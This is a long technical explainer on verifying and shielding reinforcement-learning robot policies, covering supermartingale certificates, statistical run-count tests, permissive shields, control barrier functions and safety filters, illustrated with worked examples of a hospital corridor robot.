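The proof resembles an argument about a gambler who starts with 1 euro, can't go into debt and never plays at favourable odds. The gambler has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever holding 10 euros, because a higher chance would make the average winnings positive. Similarly, V has a probability of at most 1 − p of ever rising from 1 to 1/(1 − p). It also can't stay below that level forever, because it falls by at least ε on average at every step, so the remaining runs reach the target.

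In the model-checking example, let V be 1 when the robot is close to the person, 0 when the person has left and 17 after a collision. The expected next value from "close" is 0.97 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.5 × 0 + 0.03 × 17 = 0.995, 0.005 lower than the current value of 1. All the conditions hold for p = 0.94, so the certificate proves that the collision probability is at most 6%. The exact probability was 5.8%.

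The randomness in this example comes from both the policy and the person. Žikelić and colleagues use deterministic policies, and the randomness in their experiments comes only from disturbances to the motion. The fourth condition averages over all possible next states, so the argument also works when the policy causes the randomness, but they did not test that case.

V and the policy are both neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. They are trained together, with a verifier supplying counterexamples as it does for barrier certificates. With a three-hour limit on computation, the highest certified probabilities were 93.3% on a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% on an inverted pendulum and 90.4% on a task with two obstacles. Unlike Bacci and Parker's bounds, these hold for runs of any length. They still allow failure in up to about one run in ten, which would be far too many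 for a robot that works among patients.

The method is less successful at checking a policy that already exists. Žikelić and colleagues tried to certify policies with very little training without changing them, and failed on all three tasks. When the learner could also adjust the policy, the method certified 96.7% on the two-dimensional system and 80.9% on the obstacle task but still failed on the pendulum. As with barrier certificates, a failed search doesn't show that a policy is unsafe.

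Verification is difficult partly because the verifier can check only a finite grid of states. To cover the states in between, V must fall by an extra margin at every grid point. This margin is the grid spacing multiplied by a constant that depends on how steeply V, the policy and the motion model can change. A certificate for a failure probability of one in a million has to rise from 1 at the start to a million at the unsafe states, so it will be very steep somewhere and need a very fine grid. Its natural logarithm rises only from 0 to 13.8. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) uses these certificates in logarithmic form and also checks them on a grid, using limits on steepness.

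Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, define their certificates for stochastic policies from the outset, so the chance can lie in the policy, the environment or both. They also find that reinforcement learning may already compute a certificate as a by-product. Many learners estimate a value function V(s), the expected sum of future rewards from state s, with each further step of delay multiplying a reward by a factor γ below 1. If the learner receives a reward of 1 at every step spent in the right states and 0 elsewhere, then

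W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

is a valid certificate, provided that the policy satisfies the property with probability 1 and reaches those states quickly enough on average.

In the earlier example of the robot that tosses a coin to find its charger, all the chance lies in the policy. Suppose the robot stays at the charger once it arrives, and γ is 0.9. The value at the charger is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value v in either outer cell satisfies v = 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × v), so v is 8.18. W is therefore 0 at the charger and 1.82 in the outer cells. From an outer cell, the expected next value of W is 0.91, half its current value, which proves the robot reaches the charger with probability 1.

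The certificate doesn't limit how many steps the robot takes, so it may need many. It also covers only properties that hold with probability 1, so it can't be used for a policy whose collision probability is small but positive. Abate and colleagues ran their experiments on a finite grid world, where they could compute the value function exactly. A value function that a neural network learns from samples will contain errors, and a verifier would have to check it like any other candidate. Abate and colleagues suggest that learning could eventually supply candidates for large and continuous systems, but they have not yet tried it.

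### Counting runs without a failure

Statistical guarantees don't require access to the network, and they also cover stochastic policies because each run includes new random draws. The 3/n rule used earlier for n runs without a failure approximates a more general formula at 95% confidence.

Suppose that the true failure rate is at least ε. The probability that n independent runs all succeed is then at most (1 − ε)^n. If this is no more than δ, an engineer who sees n successes can claim with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is below ε. Solving (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ for n gives

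n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the result is 4.605/0.01005 = 458.2, so the engineer needs 459 runs without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs at 95% confidence | Runs at 99% | Runs at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |

Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes only 50% more runs, but showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many. A corridor passage of 200 steps lasts 20 seconds, so 459 passages take about two and a half hours, while 4.6 million would take one robot almost three years of continuous driving.

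A large generative policy is no harder to test this way than a small network, but trials on a real robot are slow. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues described earlier, some of the real manipulation tasks had only ten trials per policy. Even ten successes out of ten would show, at 99% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 37%.

The engineer also has to set the rules of the test in advance. A test that permits one failure needs 662 runs to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Someone who plans for 459 runs without a failure, sees a failure and then starts again until a series has none can't claim that confidence, because even a policy that is too dangerous will eventually pass by chance.

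### SMC-ES

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds such a test into the training of a policy. Its algorithm begins with a small set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. An evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the network's parameters and moves towards those that work better, searches for a policy that obeys every constraint in all of these scenarios. The algorithm then tests this policy on new random scenarios. If the policy fails in any of them, the algorithm adds some of those scenarios to the set and resumes the search. It stops when a test finds no failure.

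The policies are deterministic, and the randomness comes from the starting states and disturbances. The same test would work for a stochastic policy if each scenario also included the policy's random draws.

Curcio and colleagues set both ε and δ to 1% and used simulated walking, running and swimming robots. They tested 25 policies from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection of trained policies, and only 6 passed. None of the four available policies for the humanoid, the most difficult of these robots, passed. SMC-ES produced policies that passed on every task. Its humanoid policy had a guaranteed minimum score of 12,240, above the best baseline average of 11,888. On a four-legged robot, the guaranteed minimum was 6,505, well below the best baseline average of 10,133.

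Another group of tasks rewarded speed but imposed a speed limit. SMC-ES passed its test on all six robots, while eight baseline algorithms for constrained learning averaged zero violations in only 2 of the 48 combinations of algorithm and robot. The baselines weren't designed to prevent every violation, and most use expectation constraints, which only limit average violations, so the comparison is better evidence about those constraints than about the quality of the algorithms.

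The humanoid policy took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or about 15 months on a single processor. The baselines took between 5 and 20 hours on one graphics card. Most of the extra computation comes from the evolution strategy, which needs far more simulated runs than ordinary reinforcement learning. An engineer could apply the test alone to a policy from any other source with much less computation.

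Testing one policy after another raises the same problem as restarting a failed test. If each test has a 1% chance of passing a policy that is too dangerous, ten tests have up to a 10% chance of passing at least one. The correctness proof for SMC-ES applies δ to a single test. In practice, the tests seem strict enough to make up for this. Curcio and colleagues report that a policy had to succeed in well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios, which a policy with a failure rate above 1% would do less than once in 20,000 tests.

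Curcio and colleagues call their policies "formally verified" because a theorem lets them conclude from testing, with 99% confidence, that a policy violates its specification in at most 1% of scenarios. The theorem is sound, but unlike the proofs for deterministic policies, it does not establish that the property holds in every case. The certificate also does not support their claim that their humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state", because it allows a fall in one scenario out of a hundred and covers only scenarios drawn from the simulator's distribution. A hospital robot that made 50 passages a day could hit someone every other day and still meet the same standard.

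## How does a verified set of allowed actions give choice back?

Each proof in the previous two sections covers one policy. An engineer can instead prove which actions are safe in each state and let any policy choose among them. The proof then covers every policy that keeps to the allowed actions, including stochastic policies and policies that are still learning.

In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015), the engineer first computes a permissive strategy, which lists the acceptable actions in each state. A reinforcement learner then looks for the best policy within that strategy. The engineer doesn't need to know the reward in advance, so if the nurses later decide that the corridor robot should keep to the left where it can, the robot can learn this without a new proof.

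### Leaving choices open in the verified model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) starts from a model with several permitted commands at each step. The proofs use a logic for systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion, and they have the form

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

Here ctrl is the controller's decision, plant is the physical motion that follows, and the star means the two can repeat any number of times. If the robot starts in a state that satisfies init, every state it reaches satisfies safe. The controller in the model is non-deterministic, meaning it has a list of permitted commands but no probabilities for choosing among them. The proof covers every possible sequence of choices.

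Suppose the corridor robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a stationary person and updates its command every 0.1 seconds. It can brake at 1 metre per second squared, hold its speed, or accelerate at 0.5. The model permits a command if the robot could still stop in time after following it for 0.1 seconds. If the robot holds its speed, it travels 0.1 metres and then needs 0.5 metres to stop, so the model permits holding speed when the person is at least 0.6 metres away. Accelerating requires about 0.65 metres. Between 0.5 and 0.6 metres, the robot has to brake.

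Two monitors check the robot while it runs. The controller monitor tests whether a proposed command is allowed. The model monitor compares the robot's last movement with the equations of motion. As long as the movement fits the equations, the learner chooses only among commands that pass the controller monitor. Fulton and Platzer prove that, if the model is accurate, a robot that learns this way never enters an unsafe state.

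If the movement doesn't fit the model, the algorithm lets the learner try any command, because a proof about an inaccurate model no longer justifies the restriction. For a slow robot in a hospital, braking to a stop would usually be a better response. A variant of the algorithm rewards the learner for returning to states that the model describes well. When random disturbances hit half of all steps, this variant crashed from 34 starting states and the original from 41.

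In the main test, a simulated car had to follow another car. After 100,000 training steps, Fulton and Platzer started each learned policy from 12,848 states in which a crash was avoidable.

| Learner | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, and more runs succeeded, but the car still fell too far behind the car it was following in 96% of runs. Fulton and Platzer write that the monitored learner fell behind less often than the unmonitored one, but in their own figures it fell behind more often. Their model always permits braking, so a car that brakes all the time is safe. The learner still has to find out which of the safe commands are useful.

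### Computing a shield by hand

If the model has a finite number of states, a simple procedure finds all the allowed actions. For example, a corridor might have five cells, numbered from left to right, with an alcove beside cell 3. The robot is somewhere to the left of a hospital bed that is as wide as the corridor. At each step, the bed stays still or moves one cell left. At the same time, the robot waits, moves one cell left or right, or enters the alcove from cell 3. The two collide if they end up in the same cell or try to swap cells. The robot is safe once it is in the alcove.

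Let (2, 4) stand for the state with the robot in cell 2 and the bed in cell 4. To compute the shield, the engineer repeats two steps until nothing changes:

1. Remove every action that could lead to a collision or to a state already removed.
2. Remove every state that has no actions left.

In the first round, (1, 2) loses both of its actions. If the robot waits, the bed may move into it, and if the robot moves right, it runs into the bed. In (1, 3), moving right is also ruled out in the first round, because the robot and the bed could both enter cell 2. Waiting is ruled out in the second round, because the bed might advance and produce (1, 2), which has no actions left.

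| State | Actions left after round 1 | Round in which the state goes | Allowed actions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | none | 1 | |
| (1, 3) | wait | 2 | |
| (2, 3) | left | 2 | |
| (1, 4) | wait, right | 3 | |
| (2, 4) | left, wait | 3 | |
| (1, 5) | wait, right | 4 | |
| (2, 5) | left, wait, right | stays | right |
| (3, 4) | left, alcove | stays | alcove |
| (3, 5) | left, wait, alcove | stays | wait, alcove |
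| (4, 5) | left | stays | left |

The fifth round changes nothing, so the table is complete. Checking only the next step would miss the danger in (1, 5), where the bed is four cells away and no action can cause a collision at the next step. The robot needs three steps to get into the alcove, but the bed can reach cell 3 in two.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, use the same kind of procedure and note that it always ends, because it can remove each action from each state only once. The procedure doesn't use the probability that the bed moves, so it produces the same table for a bed that moves once an hour as for one that moves at every step.

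### Before or after the policy chooses

A robot can use the table in two ways. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines each for both deterministic and stochastic policies. A pre-shield gives the policy the allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the action after the policy chooses and replaces it if it isn't allowed.

For a stochastic policy, the replacement can keep the allowed actions and rescale their probabilities. Suppose that in (3, 5) the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.5, "wait" 0.3 and "alcove" 0.2. The shield removes "left", and rescaling raises "wait" to 0.6 and "alcove" to 0.4. The probability of going left is exactly zero, which a softmax policy can't achieve on its own. If the policy had put all its probability on "left", Heck and colleagues' rule would give each of the two allowed actions a probability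 of 0.5.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two terms differently, with "pre-shielding" meaning shielding while the policy is learning and "post-shielding" meaning shielding only after deployment. Pre-shielding keeps the robot safe during training, but if the rules change, the engineer has to compute the policy again. With post-shielding, the engineer can often replace the shield and keep the policy.

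The table for the bed is maximally permissive, meaning that the procedure removed only actions that could lead to a collision or to a state in which no policy can guarantee safety. A policy that already satisfies the hard constraint never takes such an action, so the shield never changes that policy's actions, a property engineers call minimal interference.

A single best table exists because, under a hard constraint, the safety of a choice doesn't depend on what the policy does elsewhere. Every allowed action leads only to states that still have an allowed action, so a policy can mix the allowed actions in any way. The engineer can therefore merge all the safe policies into one table. The policy doesn't always have much choice, though. In the example, only one of the four remaining states has more than one allowed action.

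### Putting a price on forbidden actions

Merging becomes harder when the requirement limits an average or a probability. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) handles such requirements with multi-strategies, which give a set of allowed actions for each state. The sets are chosen so that every policy that keeps to them meets the requirement.

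In their example, a robot has to reach its goal in at most five moves on average while a second robot may get in its way. The quickest route averages 3.5 moves. The multi-strategy also allows a first move onto a different route, which averages five, so the robot has an alternative if the quickest route is closed.

Allowing an action in one state may now mean forbidding another elsewhere, so the engineer has to say which actions matter most. Each forbidden action carries a penalty, and an optimiser looks for the multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty. The problem is NP-hard, but the search finds better and better multi-strategies, and the engineer can stop it early.

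Dräger and colleagues also prove that a multi-strategy can allow more if it chooses its sets of allowed actions at random. In the earlier fast-or-slow example, passing fast had a collision probability of 0.3 and the average risk had to stay within 0.1. An ordinary multi-strategy has to forbid passing fast, but a randomised one can allow both speeds on a third of passages and only the slow speed on the rest. The average risk then can't exceed 0.1, whichever allowed speed the policy chooses.

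All this assumes that the engineer knows the probabilities exactly. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) extends the method to models that give only a range for each probability. In its example, a robot must reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.65. A fast action reaches the goal directly with a probability of about 0.78, while a medium-speed action is safer but has to succeed twice. If each probability may be wrong by up to 0.1, the fast action is still allowed, because its worst case is 0.68. The medium action falls below 0.65 because the error can affect both of its steps. With an error of at most 0.05, both actions are allowed, so measuring the robot's behaviour more precisely gives the policy more choice.

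Their multi-strategies kept between 67% and nearly 100% of the available actions in states with a choice. A single policy keeps only one action per state, or between 24% and 50% of the actions on the same tasks. Neither the number of states nor the number of choices explained the time needed. A model with 567 states and 976 actions beyond one per state took 43 to 67 minutes. A warehouse model with about 4,000 such extra actions took at most 3 seconds, and a model with 113,036 states, nearly all of which offered just one action, took 3 to 15 seconds.

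### When the robot can't see everything

A real robot often can't tell which state it is in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes shields built from the belief support, the set of all states that are possible given what the robot has seen and done so far. If a door is closed, the belief support may include states with a person behind it and states without. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the belief support.

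To compute such a shield, the engineer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. In Carr and colleagues' experiments, computing a shield took at most a few minutes.

Avoiding danger isn't enough to get a robot to its goal. The robot in the earlier example couldn't tell whether it was to the left or the right of its charger. Moving left and moving right are both safe from either side, so a shield allows both, but a robot that always moves right may push against the wall forever.

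Carr and colleagues' shields therefore also block any action after which the robot could no longer be sure of eventually reaching the goal. From every remaining situation, some sequence of allowed actions can lead to the goal. If the policy gives every allowed action a positive probability, the robot has some chance of following such a sequence by accident. If that chance is, say, at least 1% in every 20 steps, the probability that the robot has not yet arrived shrinks towards zero over time, so it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1.

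The theorem sets no limit on the number of steps. With these figures, the average could be as high as 2,000 steps, or over three minutes at ten commands per second. A deterministic policy also qualifies if it has memory and takes the allowed actions in turn. If an engineer trains a stochastic policy behind such a shield and then deploys only its most probable action, the robot is still guaranteed to stay safe but no longer guaranteed to arrive.

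In one simulated task, an agent has to escape from a faster robot. When it acted at random, it reached the goal in about 1% of runs without a shield and 8% with one. The next table shows the number of violations for a standard learning algorithm, averaged over six tasks with 5,000 training episodes each.

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
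| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield suddenly removed during training | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield gradually removed during training | 27 | 5 |

When Carr and colleagues gradually phased out the shield, the agent learned to imitate it quite well, but it still committed five violations, which is too many under a hard constraint. So a shield used in training should stay in place after deployment.

If a robot would take too long to reach its goal by chance, a shield can push the policy towards it. Anand and colleagues propose a shield that raises the probability of actions that make progress, with an adjustable strength. A robot with a nearly empty battery could increase the strength to head for the charger, and otherwise keep it low and follow its usual policy. This method requires a stochastic policy, because a deterministic one has no probabilities to adjust gradually.

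### Why local limits on risk add up

The hand-computed shield blocks an action if there is any chance that it leads to a collision the robot can't avoid. In a model where brakes can fail, this may rule out nearly everything useful. Researchers therefore introduced δ-shields, which tolerate some extra risk at each step. A δ-shield compares a proposed choice with the safest choice in the same state and allows it if

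δ · Q_min(s, d) ≤ V_min(s)

V_min(s) is the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from state s. Q_min(s, d) is the failure probability if the robot makes choice d now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. With δ = 0.5, the robot may make choice d only if Q_min(s, d) is at most twice V_min(s).

An example from Heck and colleagues, adapted here to a corridor, shows the problem. A route has three stretches. In each of the first two, the robot can either hurry, with a 10% chance of failure, or drive carefully, with none. The last stretch has a 10% chance of failure whatever the robot does, and the limit for the whole route is 20%. Hurrying once gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which is within the limit, but hurrying twice gives 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which exceeds it.

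A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows hurrying in the first stretch because this raises the failure probability from 0.10 to 0.19, which is less than double. The same figures apply in the second stretch, so the shield allows hurrying again and the robot exceeds the limit. On a route with ten optional stretches, the shield would allow hurrying in all of them, and the robot would fail 69% of the time.

### Two wards and one budget

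A better shield would keep track of the whole run, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do everything an engineer would want. Suppose the robot goes to ward A or ward B with equal probability. In each ward it can work carefully or take a shortcut that always ends in failure. The overall failure probability must be at most 0.5.

A policy that takes the shortcut in only one ward, either A or B, fails with probability 0.5, which is acceptable. A policy that takes it in both wards always fails. When the robot proposes the shortcut in ward A, the run so far does not show what the policy would have done in ward B. If the shield allows the shortcut in both wards, it allows the policy that always fails. If it blocks the shortcut in either ward, it interferes with the acceptable policy that takes it only there.

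For every failure limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive. Merging acceptable policies works for hard constraints but fails here, because two acceptable policies can combine into an unacceptable one. More computing power wouldn't help, because the missing information is about a situation that never arose.

The result applies to a mechanism that reacts only to the choices on the current run. An engineer who can analyse the whole policy, as Bacci and Parker do, can look at both wards and approve either of the first two policies, but needs a new proof for every policy.

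### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose three compromises, which differ in how they treat the situations that didn't arise.

An *optimistic shield* calculates as if the policy made the safest choice everywhere else. It adds up the extra risk taken so far and allows a choice d_k at step k as long as

Σ_k Pr(h_k) · (Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k)) ≤ ν − V_min(s_0)

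where ν is the limit and Pr(h_k) is the probability of reaching step k by the route actually taken. On the route with three stretches, the right-hand side is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Hurrying in the first stretch uses 0.09 of this. Hurrying in the second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it. In the two wards, however, each shortcut uses exactly the whole budget of 0.5, and the shield allows both.

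The policy's own randomness can cause the same problem. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to hurry in the first stretch and always hurries in the second. Whichever way the coin lands, the sum stays below 0.1, so the optimistic shield allows every choice. But the policy fails in 23% of runs, and the shield doesn't prevent this because the sum includes only the outcome that occurred.

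A *pessimistic shield* assumes that the policy takes the worst possible action everywhere else, so the robot must act carefully before it may take risks. On the three-stretch route, the worst case is 27.1%, which is above the limit, so the shield blocks hurrying in the first stretch. Driving carefully there lowers the worst case to 19%, which is within the limit, so the robot may then hurry in the second. In the two wards, the shield blocks both shortcuts.

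A *saturated shield* is a safe shield that can't allow any further policy without breaking the limit. In the two wards, it might let the robot take the shortcut with a probability of up to p in ward A and up to 1 − p in ward B. The overall failure probability is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Every value of p gives a different saturated shield, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one, so the engineer has to decide how to divide the risk between the patients of the two wards.

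| Shield | Always keeps to the limit | Leaves every acceptable policy unchanged | Shortcuts allowed in the two wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-shield | No | No | Neither |
| Optimistic | No | Yes | Both |
| Pessimistic | Yes | No | Neither |
| Saturated | Yes | No, but no safe shield allows more | One, or a share of each |

Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they build towards one from a log of what the robot did or tried to do. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and add the logged choices one at a time. After each addition, they recalculate the worst failure probability that the shield would permit, and they keep the addition only if that probability is still within the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because early entries can use up the permitted failure probability.

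The robot can also build the shield while it works, but then it has to update the shield only between runs. If it updated the shield at every step, it could arrive in ward A, find the budget unused and allow the shortcut, and it would have done the same in ward B if it had arrived there instead.

### How much more the new shields allow

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on two drone delivery tasks, a slippery corridor with a pit, and a power management task. The table gives results for an agent that maximises reward and ignores safety. Each entry shows the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed, then the resulting failure probability. The additive δ-shield allows risk to increase by a fixed amount at each step, rather than by a multiple. The classical shield allows only the safest actions.

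| Task | Limit | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Built while working | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.1 | 2%, 0 | 2%, 0 | 20%, 0.10 | 20%, 0.10 |
| Power management | 0.01 | 77%, 0 | 100%, 0.48 | 79%, 0.01 | 79%, 0.01 |
| Drone delivery | 0.2 | 21%, 0 | 100%, 0.24 | 54%, 0.16 | 66%, 0.20 |
| Larger drone delivery | 0.2 | 16%, 0 | 92%, 0.14 | 73%, 0.20 | 74%, 0.20 |

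On the power management task, the δ-shield blocked nothing, and the agent failed 48 times as often as the limit permitted. On the larger drone task, the agent happened to stay within the limit with the δ-shield, which allowed more actions than the new shields, but an engineer couldn't have relied on this without checking the policy separately. In these tests, the pessimistic shield was hardly less restrictive than the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

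The new shields helped much less when the agent on the smaller drone task acted at random. They allowed 72% of its actions, the same as the classical shield, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a whole history, so the log is little help in predicting its next run. A version that uses only the current state, not the history, allowed up to 81% in this case, though it was often more restrictive than the others elsewhere.

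Shields built from a log usually came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 additions. The slowest shield handled around 700 choices per second on one processor core, while the corridor robot needs only ten, and none used more than 500 megabytes of memory.

### The finite model behind every shield

Since a shield never analyses the policy's network, all the difficulty moves into the model of the robot and its surroundings.

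If the only requirement is to avoid bad states, the model can include movements that never happen. Carr and colleagues prove that the shield then becomes more restrictive than necessary but stays safe. Leaving out a movement that does happen is dangerous. For example, the hand-computed shield allows the robot to wait in (3, 5), where the bed may hit it if the bed can sometimes roll two cells in one step. Fulton and Platzer's model monitor would detect the unexpected movement, but only after the collision.

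A shield that works with a failure budget needs correct transition probabilities as well as a correct list of possible movements. Heck and colleagues assume that the engineer knows every probability exactly. If the real brakes fail twice as often as those in the model, the robot can exceed its failure budget even though the shield works as designed.

The model must also be small enough to compute a shield from. The five-cell corridor ignores momentum, but a real robot's state has to include its speed. Cano and colleagues prove that when a vehicle's speed, acceleration and higher derivatives of position are limited, a shield may have to store one more past position for each additional limited derivative. On a simulated grid of about 65,000 positions with limits on four derivatives, their fastest method took 24 seconds. When the vehicle could move faster and three of the four limits were looser,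 none of their methods finished within a minute. The fastest method had discarded almost 90% of the cases early because the speed limits were tight, and it could discard none under the looser ones.

A modest model for the hospital robot would need eight numbers to describe the robot's position, heading and speed and one person's position and velocity. If each number can take 20 values, the model has about 26 billion states, and adding a second person multiplies that by 160,000. Engineers can shrink the model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, or they can use a shield only for decisions such as whether to enter a corridor, where a coarse grid is good enough. A short list of actions suits such decisions much better than it suits a steering angle, which can take any value in a range.

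## How is a continuous robot command filtered, and what does filtering do to the policy?

A filter for continuous commands, such as speeds and steering angles, has to compute at every step whether the proposed command is safe, because a table of allowed actions isn't practical. If the command is unsafe, the filter needs a rule for choosing another one. That rule affects how the robot moves and, if the policy is still learning, what it learns.

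### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(s) is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. It resembles the barrier certificates described earlier with the sign reversed, but here it limits commands instead of certifying a fixed policy. Suppose the state changes at the rate m(s) + b(s)a, where m is the motion without any command and b is the effect of the command a. The filter accepts a only if

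∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s)a) ≥ −α · h(s)

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The constant α sets how quickly h may fall as the robot approaches the boundary. At h = 0, h isn't allowed to fall, so the robot can't leave the safe set.

If the policy proposes a command a_p, the filter solves

minimise ‖a − a_p‖² subject to the condition above

Because the condition is linear in a, this is a quadratic program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

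Suppose the corridor robot is 0.8 metres from an obstacle, has to stay at least 0.5 metres away, and controls its velocity directly. Let x be the distance and u its rate of change, which is negative when the robot approaches. Then h = x − 0.5 = 0.3, and h changes at the rate u. With α = 1 per second, the condition is u ≥ −0.3, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.3 metres per second. The filter passes a proposal of −0.2 unchanged and turns −0.5 into −0.3. The limit falls to 0.1 metres per second at 0.6 metres and to zero at 0.5 metres.

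This example assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly. For a robot that controls its acceleration, the engineer could adapt the earlier braking certificate to h = d − v²/2, where d is the distance to a stationary person and v is the speed. At 1 metre per second, the robot may hold its speed only while αh is at least 1. With α = 1 per second, it has to start braking 1.5 metres from the person. With α = 10 per second, it can wait until 0.6 metres, as in the previous section's model with monitors. A higher α lets the robot brake later but leaves less room for delays and errors.

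Finding h is the difficult part. Krasowski and colleagues point out that it is hard when obstacles move, and that computing a barrier function automatically can take time exponential in the number of state variables.

### Keeping a fallback manoeuvre available

A predictive filter executes a proposed command only if a verified fallback manoeuvre will still be available afterwards. This requires some states in which the robot can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still, and a way to check that the fallback reaches one of them, but not a formula for the whole safe set.

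The safety proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest, where its fallback is to stay put. Now suppose that it has a verified fallback at some later step, and the policy proposes a command. There are two cases:

- The filter finds a safe fallback from every state that the command could lead to. The robot executes the command and stores the new fallback.
- The filter finds none. The robot executes the first command of the stored fallback, and the rest of that manoeuvre remains available at the next step.

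In both cases the robot has a verified fallback at the next step, so it always has one. The proof holds even if the solver fails or runs out of time, because the robot can continue with the stored manoeuvre.

Suppose people move at no more than 2 metres per second, and the hard constraint is that the robot must be stationary whenever it touches someone. The policy outputs a command to hold 1 metre per second for another 0.1 seconds. Braking then takes 1 second. In those 1.1 seconds the robot covers 0.6 metres and a person could cover 2.2, so the filter accepts the command only if nobody is within 2.8 metres. At half the speed, the required distance is about 1.4 metres.

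The constraint, which Krasowski and colleagues call passive safety, allows a person to walk into a stationary robot, so standing still is a valid end state. If the robot also had to avoid people who walk into it, the safe end states would change as people moved, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to make the induction work.

### Projection, replacement and masking

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to deal with unsafe commands. Projection changes the command to the nearest safe one, as the quadratic program does. Replacement substitutes a safe command, which may be random or a fixed fallback such as stopping. Masking prevents the policy from choosing an unsafe command.

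To compare them, suppose the robot's velocity can range from −1 to 1 metre per second. Obstacles 0.8 metres ahead and behind limit safe velocities to between −0.3 and 0.3. The policy proposes velocities from a normal distribution with a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so half of its proposals are unsafe.

| Intervention | Effect on the proposals | Average velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Unsafe ones all become −0.3 | −0.26 |
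| Random replacement | Unsafe ones spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 | −0.11 |
| Replacement by stopping | Unsafe ones all become 0 | −0.11 |
| Masking by truncation | Unsafe ones disappear, and safe ones become twice as likely | −0.22 |
| Masking by rescaling | Every velocity shrinks to 30% of its value | −0.09 |

Projection puts half the probability on the limit, while masking keeps it spread over a range of commands. With projection, a learning robot therefore tries the limit repeatedly and explores the other safe commands less. Krasowski and colleagues also found that a command at the limit often leaves few safe commands at the next step, and after several unsafe proposals in a row the robot may have almost no safe commands left.

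Projection and replacement leave safe proposals unchanged, so an engineer can add them to a trained policy. Rescaling changes safe proposals too, so a policy has to train with it to learn, for example, that an output of −1 now produces a command of −0.3.

Projection also removes information needed for learning. Proposals of −0.4 and −0.9 both become −0.3 and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor either. A learner that differentiates the executed command with respect to the proposal gets zero everywhere beyond the limit. A simple remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes.

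The engineer must also decide whether to record the command the learner proposed or the one the robot executed. Some algorithms can learn from actions their current policy did not choose. Others, such as PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, assume that a recent version of the policy chose the actions, so recording the filter's commands breaks this assumption.

### Building a distribution with only safe actions

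Policy-gradient methods for stochastic policies require the derivative of the logarithm of an action's probability density with respect to the policy's parameters. A projected policy has no density at the limit, because half the probability falls on that single point. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, look for a distribution that gives only safe actions and is practical to sample from and differentiate.

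The obvious method is to redraw until a command is safe, which has the same effect as truncation. This takes two draws on average in the velocity example, but would take about 740 if the mean were three standard deviations beyond the limit. With a predictive filter, each check may require solving an optimisation problem. Gros and Zanon also consider a softmax over the controller's costs, with an infinite cost for unsafe commands, but sampling from it typically requires many optimisations too.

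Their own method adds the randomness to the optimisation problem. For the velocity example, counting only the obstacle ahead, it amounts to choosing the u that minimises

½(u − μ)² + d · u − τ · log(u + 0.3)

Here μ is the policy's preferred velocity and d is a random number. Without the last term, the solution is μ − d if that is safe and −0.3 otherwise, so half the probability would again pile up at the limit. The logarithmic term rises towards infinity as u approaches −0.3 and keeps the solution strictly inside the safe set. With τ = 0.001, the results are:

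| μ − d | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed velocity | −0.295 | −0.291 | −0.268 | −0.191 |

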